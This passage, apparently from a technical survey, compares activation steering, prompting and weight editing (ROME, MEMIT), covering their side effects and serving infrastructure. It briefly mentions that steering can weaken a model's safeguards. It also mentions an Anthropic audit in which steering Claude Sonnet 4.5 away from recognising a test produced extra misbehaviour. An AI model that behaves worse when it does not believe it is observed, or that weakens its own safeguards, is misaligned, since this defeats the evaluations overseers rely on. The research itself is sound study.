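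*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) found the same division on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Its method removes from a steering vector the directions along which unrelated concepts also vary. Prompting kept its lead on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 on the Llama model, but steering did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion. On Gemma-2-9B, steering scored 89 for expressing emotions against 77 for prompting. However, the researchers tuned their method separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short, standard instruction to focus on the concept. On truthfulness, that instruction made Gemma-2-9B worse than no instruction at all, which suggests a poor prompt more than a limit of prompting. A check of the automatic scores against 23 human raters found the same ranking of the steering methods, but it did not include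 prompting.

None of these comparisons used a model near the current frontier. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B. Apart from Qwen3-8B and the Gemma-3 models that RePS was tested on, nearly all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Prompting has probably improved most since then, because developers train each new model to follow instructions more reliably. Steering might have improved too, since the better-trained methods also score higher on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B. The narrow wins over prompting are therefore weak evidence of which method would work better on current models.

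### Is steering cheaper?

Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, found little basis for advocates' frequent claim that steering takes less computation than prompting. They reason that adding one vector takes almost no computation, while a model has to process an instruction in every conversation. Wu also led the work on AxBench and RePS, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

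A model keeps stored results for every token in its context, and an instruction takes up a share of that memory equal to its share of the tokens. A 100-token instruction in a 4,096-token context takes up 2.4%. Wu estimates that a steering vector needs about 0.02%. The saving is small, and it becomes a smaller share of the memory as contexts get longer. At 4,096 tokens, either method adds well under 1% to the computation for each new token. Some of the figures in Wu's note are inconsistent, but the share-of-context argument doesn't depend on them.

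Steering could save more computation when the texts are very short. If a service labels millions of 20-word messages, a 100-token instruction makes up most of the input, and replacing it with a vector would avoid most of the processing. None of the comparisons above tests this case, and fine-tuning would also make the instruction unnecessary.

At the price Wu and colleagues give for AxBench, all 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. Most of the effort in steering goes into finding a strength that works and connecting the result to the software that runs the model. The AxBench procedure tests 14 strengths on 10 requests, so the developer has to generate and score 140 answers per concept. To try out a prompt, the developer types a sentence and reads the answer. HyperSteer removes much of the work per concept, but only after somebody has trained the second network for that particular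 model.

The token-by-token method learns traits and formats from responses that a prompt has already produced successfully. A developer who can supply those responses already has a working prompt, and so needs some other reason to replace it.

### Where a prompt is a poor instrument

The best such reason is that a user may try to override the prompt. An instruction to avoid a topic is text in the same context as the user's messages, and a user can write something that gets the model to ignore it. Wu and colleagues tested vectors trained with RePS for this purpose. When an activation has a component along the vector's direction, the intervention subtracts that component and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma models this kept working under attacks that defeated instructions in the prompt. The user's messages can't turn off the subtraction, though a model might still reach the forbidden topic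 in a way that doesn't use the direction. The tests included Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are somewhat newer and larger than the models behind most of the evidence for steering. Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative, since it also leaves no instruction for the user to override.

Long conversations are a second case, with thinner evidence. Xenos and colleagues had Qwen3-8B hold 20-turn conversations on five concepts and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With the concept in the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), the share fell from 91% to 71%. With their steering method, it fell from 93% to 80%. Most other steering methods did far worse than the system prompt, and a plain contrast vector fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. So an intervention's effect doesn't automatically last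 longer than an instruction's, even though the software applies the intervention at every token. The experiment also didn't test restating the instruction every few turns, which a developer could do.

The advantage of steering that researchers mention most often is graded control. A prompt can ask a model to be "slightly" or "very" formal, but it cannot set formality to 0.3. Steering strength is set with a number, though the usable range is hard to know in advance. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest setting that kept the drop in score on each of three standard tests within a fixed limit, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours. Raj then checked each setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.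 Some failures at the strictest limit may be statistical noise, since each test had about 1,500 questions, which leaves a margin of error of roughly a point. The usable range also differed between models and behaviours, so a developer has to measure it again for each one. The study did not include prompting, so it can't show whether a few carefully worded instructions would give enough gradation.

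Practitioners still choose steering strength largely by rules of thumb, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). The paper suggests first finding the strength at which the output visibly breaks down, then searching below it for the value that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

Steering may also suit people who recognise what they want but can't describe it. They can sort texts into those they like and those they don't, and compute a vector from the difference. But the vector also captures any other difference between the two groups. When Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples for a concept from a single cluster of topics, a simple vector built from them lost 46% of its AxBench score, because it had mostly captured the topic. Their own method lost 12%, but it needs examples of several other concepts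 for comparison, which someone sorting their favourite texts probably doesn't have. That person could also paste the favourites into a prompt and ask for more like them, but none of these studies compares this with steering.

In some experiments, such as Anthropic's steering experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers can't use prompting because telling the model what they want would change what they are trying to measure. Researchers testing whether a particular direction causes a behaviour can't use it either, since a prompt changes many activations at once. For them, a method that scores below prompting on AxBench can still be the right one, as long as its side effects don't obscure the result.

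## What side effects do interventions have, and can a user foresee them?

Nobody can list everything an intervention on a language model might affect, because the same weights and activations help produce answers on unrelated subjects. An engineer who changes a function in an ordinary program, by contrast, can search for every place that calls it and test those places. Prompting and fine-tuning also have unintended effects, but a person who edits one fact or adds one vector expects a small change, and experiments show that the change often reaches much further.

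### How ROME rewrites a fact

Weight editing is meant to be the most precise kind of intervention. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME to test an idea about where models store facts, and they did not intend it for large-scale use. Their patching experiments pointed to feed-forward steps in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, so they treated the output matrix W of one such step as a lookup table. Its input at that token, called the key k, identifies the subject. Its output Wk, called the value, carries what the model has learned about that subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

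1. It runs "Space Needle" through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the inputs to W at the last token of the name. The average is the key k\*.
2. It searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model name Paris as the tower's city. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. It changes W so that the key k\* now produces the value v\*:

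W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the changes to W that produce v\* exactly, this one disturbs the values of the other keys least in total. It still disturbs them. Multiplying the new matrix by some other key k gives

W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit therefore also pushes every other subject towards Paris, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the Space Needle's. If C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the push and one with the key (0, 1) gets none. A user who knows only the subjects' names cannot tell which keys overlap.

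In the original tests of ROME, the spillover looked small. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 99.9% of ROME's edits made the new answer more likely than the old one. For neighbouring subjects that shared the old answer, the correct answer remained more likely 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. After plain fine-tuning of one layer, that figure was only 10.3%. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. They also pointed out that an edit works in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it names as Seattle's landmark.

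### One edit and its neighbours

A correct edit has to change some other facts as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and built a test for them. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
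| Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do? | The answer now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded the label |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The same as for Prince, since this is his full name |
| Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
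| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average scores for ROME and two other editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. The edited models did well on questions that used alternative names and much worse on most others. They often got facts wrong that should have stayed the same, especially when the subject was famous. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME got only 20.6% of these right. It got 78.0% right when the researchers left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME did better on the larger ones.

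An edit can also change logically unrelated answers. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The standard test misses this because it never mentions the edited subject before asking about another one. When the researchers put the edited statement before each test question, the score of GPT-J after a ROME edit fell from 79% to 33%. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the added statement itself accounts for some of the drop, but less than half.

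Some of this spillover is predictable. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the activations for pairs of facts were at one middle layer before any editing. They then edited one fact in each pair and recorded how much the model's output for the other shifted. Across five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between similarity and shift ran from about 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. ROME's formula would lead one to expect this, since facts with similar activations should have overlapping keys.

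A developer could use these scores to decide which facts to recheck after an edit. But the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a shift, not whether the answer becomes wrong. And it can rank only facts that somebody has already written down; Baser and colleagues had 11,427 of them, a tiny part of what a model can be asked.

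### Edited models under realistic conditions

Most editing papers report near-perfect success. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this success came from how researchers ran the tests. The usual procedure feeds the model the correct answer token by token while it responds, so one wrong token cannot lead to another. It also cuts the response off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after that point. For example, one edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the end of April Fools' Day but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

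They let the models generate freely and stop by themselves, on ordinary questions that the models had previously got wrong. Success after a single edit to Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5% across six methods, against the roughly 96% that earlier work had reported. They also tried making 1,000 edits one after another. For Llama-3-8B the results were:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
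|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FT-M (restricted fine-tuning) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE (separate memory for edits) | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE (separate memory for edits) | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged, but its edits hardly ever appeared in the responses. MEMIT, which can make many edits at once, did better when it made all 1,000 in a single batch, though no method reached 30% in that experiment either. Later work has begun to adopt the stricter procedure. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results from free generation alongside the usual ones.

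The damage from successive edits can stay hidden for hundreds of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general language skills held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. A team that tested the model after 500 edits would have had little reason to expect this. The researchers split each weight matrix into directions and found that much of the model's general ability depends on the few that the matrix amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually rotate these directions. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that would change these directions, and they tested it on up to 20,000 successive edits.

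Other recent editors can also make many more edits than ROME or MEMIT before the model degrades. *HiEdit* (2026) reports good general scores after 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, and *EngramEdit* (2026), which edits a separate lookup memory, reports keeping over 96% of the original score after 5,000. Editing whole passages is harder than editing single facts. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two rival methods reduced scores on three language tasks to near zero within 100 such edits, while the new method kept scores close to the original after 500. Some recent editors can therefore make a thousand edits without ruining the model. However, these figures come from the inventors of each method, and mostly from short standard tasks.

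Such tasks can miss important damage. Many deployed systems look up documents and pass them to the model, which then has to weigh them against what it learned in training. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits, using questions about facts that nobody had edited. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. After MEMIT edits, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%, although the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 62.75% to 60.5%. Real searches rarely return such a misleading set of documents, so the drop in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

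Anand found nearly the same fall, to 47.1%, after a cautious round of LoRA fine-tuning that left the MMLU score unchanged. Fine-tuning can therefore do the same kind of hidden damage. Fear of such damage may help explain why engineers prefer prompts over weight editing, but it doesn't explain well why they prefer fine-tuning over weight editing.

In the same experiment, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%. These three mostly used settings that the methods' developers had published. One of the three combinations used AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect unrelated knowledge.

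The usual check on unrelated knowledge is also weak, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 2,000 questions from a popular test set agreed with the official ones only about 33% of the time. An edit cannot destroy correct knowledge on the rest, because the model had none. The common token-by-token score barely distinguished the two groups, giving 40.6% for questions the model could answer and 37.6% for those it could not. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using the official answers.

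### What happens as steering strength rises

The side effects of steering stop when the operator turns it off, but while it is on, steering more strongly does not always produce more of the intended behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses. The behaviours included pirate speech, extraversion, deception, double spacing and imitating Marie Curie. As strength increased, the behaviour generally became more pronounced, peaked, and then faded as the text became incoherent. Coherence and relevance to the question declined throughout. Some formatting behaviours were exceptions and kept benefiting from more strength.

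A developer probably cannot predict how well a steering vector will work from the separation between its positive and negative examples. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between this separation and the strength of the resulting behaviour, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fifty data points are enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The paper is also unclear about whether "separation" means a distance between activations or a difference in behaviour scores.

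The type of behaviour is only a rough guide to the results. Public figures came out worst throughout, perhaps because a vector cannot supply biographical knowledge. The paper's analyses disagree about the other types. In one, personas and formatting reach the highest peaks, while in another, personality traits score 90.8 out of 100 and personas only 67.1. More examples helped, at least for a "vegan" persona, where vectors built from larger sets could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

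In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on summarisation, a task closer to real products. They had 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers, and steered the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of the summaries. Quality dropped at steering strengths beyond about 2 in either direction. The models first made up facts that suited the target, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Sentiment steering led to more invented facts than readability steering did, presumably because making a summary more cheerful requires adding cheerful events.

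Invented facts are a greater problem for a tester than summaries that repeat one word, which anyone can spot. A fluent summary containing a made-up fact looks fine until someone compares it with the article. Larger models' summaries degraded less at a given steering strength. Steering rarely changed properties other than the target, with the main exception that steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative. However, the researchers could only find changes in the properties they measured.

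Combining moderate steering with a matching prompt gave the best balance of control and quality. When prompted for positive or negative sentiment, Gemma 3 12B needed a steering strength of only about 0.5 to shift the sentiment as far as steering alone did at 1.5. Because the prompt produces part of the shift, the developer can use strengths well below those that degrade the text.

Some side effects affect behaviour well outside what a developer is watching. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards.

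### Components that do not steer

A user who steers with an SAE component usually relies on its label. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many components act as usable controls in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They turned one component at a time up to its maximum and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 concepts. A component scores close to 1 if it moves all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon", and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n concepts. They set the threshold for "steerable" at 0.10, the score for an even spread over ten concepts.

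In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of components typically passed. In one layer, the researchers tested 12,000 components, of which 1,322 passed and about 100 moved all the probability to one concept. Those that failed had little effect or affected hundreds of concepts at once. Some of these may be steerable in ways the test could not detect, because they work only in combination with other components or because the vocabulary has no word for what they represent. A component that passes may still not be a sensible control, since one that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" would pass.

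Developers who want to offer SAE components as controls will therefore probably have to test each one and discard most of them. The rest can still be valuable. Joseph and colleagues suppressed selected components in CLIP and made it much harder to fool with misleading words written on an image, such as "tiger" across a picture of something else. Better training may also increase the share of usable components. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows examples in which a modified SAE steers an image generator with less visual noise than an ordinary SAE.

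### States that no prompt produces

Developers test models mainly by giving them prompts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering puts a model into internal states that almost surely no prompt can produce.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt's activations can be treated as a single point in a continuous space, and these points are isolated from one another. If someone moves one of them by a random vector, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero.

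Mishra and colleagues show that steering vectors almost surely miss the reachable points, even though the vectors come from the model's own activations and so could have a hidden relationship to those points. They fix any two prompts and treat the distance between the steered activation from one and the ordinary activation from the other as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has probability zero of hitting. The researchers construct one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero, so a randomly initialised model will almost surely show no match. Earlier work implies that ordinary training preserves this. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token will almost surely miss at the next.

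The theorem concerns exact matches and assumes infinitely precise numbers. Real computers round numbers, and slightly different activations can lead to the same text. The theorem also applies to steering too weak for anyone to notice, so an unreachable state is not necessarily harmful.

No prompt will put an unsteered model into the states it enters when steered, so a developer has to repeat the tests with steering switched on. It also means that a harmful response produced by steering does not prove that a user could get the same response with a prompt. The same problem affects audits such as Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra misbehaviour there may have appeared because the model no longer recognised the test, but some of it may have come from the unusual activations themselves.

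### What a developer can check before deployment

A developer with access to the model can catch many of these problems. The most useful test set is a sample of the product's own requests. The developer runs them with and without the intervention, letting the model generate freely until it stops on its own. Comparing output probabilities on the same requests can reveal shifts that have not yet changed any answer. For an edited fact, the developer can test paraphrases, facts that follow from it, facts with similar activations, and unrelated questions that mention the edited subject. General ability, the handling of retrieved documents and the safeguards need separate tests. A developer who makes successive edits has to repeat all these tests regularly, since Llama 3 collapsed with little warning.

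These checks catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to look for. Before Anand's experiment, a team could have run every standard editing test without learning that its model had become worse at judging documents. Inspecting the edit itself would not have helped much either, because the harm came from the combined changes MEMIT made to five layers. When Anand applied the change to any one layer alone, it had almost no effect on how the model weighed documents.

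Rare failures are hard to rule out even when the developer knows what to look for. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day.

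## What does it take to run an intervention on a deployed model?

Even after building a steering vector and testing its side effects, a developer needs access to the model's activations, as well as software that can change them while the model serves many users at once. Prompting requires neither. The software has improved a great deal since 2025, but it only helps people who can get the model's weights.

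### Access to the strongest models

Companies that sell access to their models through an API generally keep the weights secret and don't let customers read activations (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). A provider could still sell steering without revealing activations, by letting customers pick a trait and a strength and applying the steering on its own servers. Goodfire's Ember worked roughly like this, and Neuronpedia, which hosts the *Gemma-3-27B-IT* page, also has a steering tool, but both are built around open-weight models. Anthropic, whose models are closed, came close in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration of a model steered to be obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Users could chat with it, but Anthropic had chosen the concept and the strength. Providers have some reason for caution, since steering towards a harmless trait can weaken a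 model's safeguards.

Most people who want to steer a model therefore have to use an open-weight one and accept somewhat weaker performance. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both measures exclude unreleased models.

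For many products, a delay of three or four months is a small drawback. By Raschka's measure, a developer who steers Kimi K3.1 Pro in December has a model about as good as the best one available to rent at the start of September.

Running such a model is harder than downloading it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of processor memory at the usual research precision, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion. In their sample of interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published after February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, although much better open-weight models were available by then. Small models are good enough for some research questions, but the team suspects that engineering and hardware held back many of these researchers, even though they were specialists.

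### Research code and serving engines

Changing an activation on a single machine takes only a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library researchers use to write most models, lets the user attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

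Research code is slow. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three ways of running the same 8-billion-parameter model on 256 school mathematics problems. Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual choice for research, produced 24 tokens per second when it processed one problem at a time and 654 in batches of 32. The serving engine vLLM produced 13,393. A company that gave up vLLM to steer its model might need about 20 times as many processors for the same traffic.

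Part of vLLM's speed comes from a technique that prevents hooks from running. To produce one token, a graphics processor runs a long series of small operations, and normally the computer's main processor has to launch each one. Serving engines avoid this by recording the whole series once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single launch. *CoRun* (2026) describes how they add dummy tokens to a batch of 31 so that it fits a recording made for 32. A hook is Python code that the main processor runs between two layers. During a replay, the main processor does nothing between layers, so the hook never runs.

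Developers can switch the recordings off, but then they lose the speed the recordings provide. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a serving system built for interpretability, found that steering a single layer increased the average delay between tokens by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, two popular research libraries.

A better solution is to build one extra addition into the recording, h + s, where s is a reserved block of memory. This is possible because the values stored in memory can change between replays, even though the recording's operations and memory addresses are fixed, according to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026). The reserved block normally holds zeros, and the software writes αv into it before a replay to steer the model. This works well for a constant vector, but a method that decides how strongly to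 steer at each token needs its decision rule in the recording as well.

vLLM offers official places to plug in extra code, but they come too late. *Undercurrent* (2026) notes that such code sees only the final logits, after every layer has finished.

Weight editing avoids this problem because the edited model differs only in some of its weights, so the engine can run it like any other model. A constant steering vector can sometimes be built into the model too, since adding it is equivalent to changing a bias. But many current models have no bias at the relevant point, and a built-in vector would apply the same steering to every user. Adjusting the steering for each request is the hardest to support, though this flexibility is supposed to be what makes steering attractive.

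### One steered request in a batch

Suppose that three customers, A, B and C, are using one model at the same moment. Only B has asked for steering, with the toy vector (−1, 2, 1) that favoured "lovely" over "awful", at strength 0.5. A and B are each waiting for the next token of a reply, and C has just sent a prompt of three tokens. The engine stacks all five activations and processes them in one pass:

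| Row | Token | Activation | Software adds | Next layer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's reply | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 1 | B's reply | (2, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 1, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| 2 | C's prompt, first token | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | C's prompt, second token | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| 4 | C's prompt, third token | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

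The steering software has to look up which customer each row belongs to, because the activations don't show it. It uses two lists that the engine keeps: the order of the requests (A, B, C) and the row where each one starts (0, 1, 2). Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from the UK's AI Security Institute, works this way.

By the next pass, the rows may have moved. If A's reply has ended, B can move up to row 0, and C, whose prompt has been processed, now needs only row 1. If the software kept adding the vector to row 1, it would steer C instead of B. C's reply would become oddly enthusiastic, and neither customer would see an error message.

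Large models require more bookkeeping because they run on several processors. Often each processor holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the processors combine their results so that each has the same activation. The vLLM-lens plug-in then has to add the steering vector on every processor, or the copies of the activation would differ. It needs only one copy to read an activation.

Caching can cause errors too. Engines save the results for a common opening, such as a system prompt, and reuse them when another request starts with the same text. If the saved results came from a steered request, some of the steering would affect the next customer's reply, unless the software keeps steered and unsteered results apart.

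### Steering plug-ins

According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the plug-in began when a colleague at IBM asked whether researchers' techniques worked on vLLM, and most did not. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 conference papers, in which vLLM's own tools for reading internals covered about 12% of them and the paper's plug-in covered 100%.

To steer a model with vLLM Hook, a developer writes a short configuration file that specifies the model, layers, vector and strength. Individual requests can override these settings. In Ko and Chen's demonstration on a small Phi-3 model, a steering job took 25 seconds with Hugging Face's library and about 2.7 seconds with the plug-in, which is almost the same time vLLM took without steering. The November 2026 version builds steering into the recorded graphs by default.

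Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, which also runs on vLLM, and advertise it as 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than existing frameworks. Those frameworks, pyreft and repeng, run on Hugging Face's library, so much of the speedup comes from vLLM itself. The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A6000 processor, with steering at all 28 layers and replies of up to 2,048 tokens:

| Software | Tokens per second, batched |
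|---|---|
| repeng | 317 |
| pyreft | 653 |
| EasySteer | 7,074 |
| vLLM without steering | 7,563 |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison for a company that already uses vLLM, and they show that steering slows generation by 6.5%. With replies of up to 128 tokens, the slowdown was 12%. The real slowdown may be larger, because the unsteered engine generated only 68 tokens per second on a single request, which is slow for such a small model and suggests that it ran without recorded graphs. EasySteer now has a mode that uses them, but *OrigaMI* found that this mode supports only some kinds of steering, and conditional steering is not one of them.

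The vLLM-lens plug-in lets a user attach a vector to a single request and specify the layer, the strength and, if needed, particular token positions. It supports models spread across several machines. A user who wants a type of intervention it doesn't include has to edit its source code.

Researchers who can't host a large model can send their experiments to NDIF, a set of shared servers supported by the US National Science Foundation. They write the experiment with NNsight, which records the operations in an "intervention graph" instead of running them. The graph lists which activations to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results. A server that already has the model loaded inserts these steps between the model's own steps and sends back only the values the user asked for. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models,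 and PatchLens, a tool for running patching experiments, uses these servers. NDIF is for research, though, so a company still needs its own servers for its customers.

vLLM itself can now read activations, but it can't change them. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a built-in feature that saves the activations for a prompt, mainly to help train small models that speed up generation. One condition was that it must not slow down ordinary use, since most deployments have no need for activations. For an 8,000-token text and four layers of Qwen3-8B, the saved data come to 268 megabytes. A steering vector for the same model has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 kilobytes, so the amount of data can't be what keeps steering out of vLLM. Low demand seems a likelier reason.

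As long as steering depends on outside plug-ins, their developers have to keep up with an engine that changes daily. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM merged 1,918 changes in June 2026. Ko and colleagues have already replaced the mechanism that attaches vLLM Hook to the engine.

### Ramp's Steer

Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, built a public website where a visitor can name almost any concept, such as existentialism, and chat with a model steered towards it. Ramp describes the work in detail in *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*. The system builds each steering vector from about 70 pairs of sentences that have the same structure but different topics. When the team steered the model towards expense management and asked about temperature fluctuations, the model compared them to reimbursement cycles.

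Ramp had to host the model, a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Since Steer earns no money, the company didn't want to pay for idle processors, so it let them shut down when nobody was using the site. The next visitor then waited 60 to 120 seconds for the first token while the model loaded. Ramp cut this to between 5 and 12 seconds by saving a snapshot of the processor's memory with the model already in it. (DimSteer, a prototype with steering sliders, had response delays as well.)

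The wait came from running a private copy of a model with few users, not from the steering vector, which is tiny. Customers of a large provider rarely have this wait because they share models that are always in use. A company that wants to steer a model has to accept it even if the steering software is free and works perfectly.

Steer did not serve Ramp's paying customers. Ramp calls it an experimental project and doesn't mention using it in the expense software. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026), which summarizes Ramp's account, nonetheless describes the steering as "production-ready". Readers who count published case studies could easily mistake demonstrations like Steer for commercial use.

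### Replacing the model

Ramp first built Steer on Qwen 2.5 7B, which sometimes switched to Mandarin mid-answer when the steering was strong. Switching to Gemma stopped this, but Ramp had to choose new layers, compute new vectors, find new steering strengths and repeat its tests.

Qwen has 28 layers and Gemma has 62, so the layers chosen for the old model could not simply be reused on the new one. Ramp generated 1,280 responses to compare eight sets of layers at five strengths. Steering five evenly spaced layers produced no unusable responses, even at 0.75, the highest strength tested. Steering twelve neighbouring late layers made 83% of responses unusable at 0.55. Some of that difference must come from adding the vector twelve times instead of five, but position also mattered, since steering twelve layers in the middle of the network made only 13% of responses unusable at 0.75.

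The old vectors did not fit, because an activation in the Qwen model has 3,584 numbers and one in Gemma has 5,376. When a new version of a model keeps the same activation size, the old vector will fit, but the developer still has to check that it does the same thing. Computing a new vector is quick. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) cites about 666 trillion operations to train a vector for one concept with ReFT-r1, which takes a data-centre processor a matter of seconds. SAE components are harder to replace, because somebody first has to train an SAE on the new model, and then the user has to find the right component again.

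Steering strengths don't carry over from one model to another either. Ramp's settings for Qwen were at first far too strong for Gemma. Yet its final presets are higher on Gemma (0.55 to 1) than on Qwen (0.25 to 0.55), presumably because the final Gemma version steers only five layers, while the Qwen version steered sixteen. The right strength therefore depends on the model and the layers steered. It also depends on the concept, as Ramp discovered when it tuned three presets on the concept "Ramp" and reused them for everything else.

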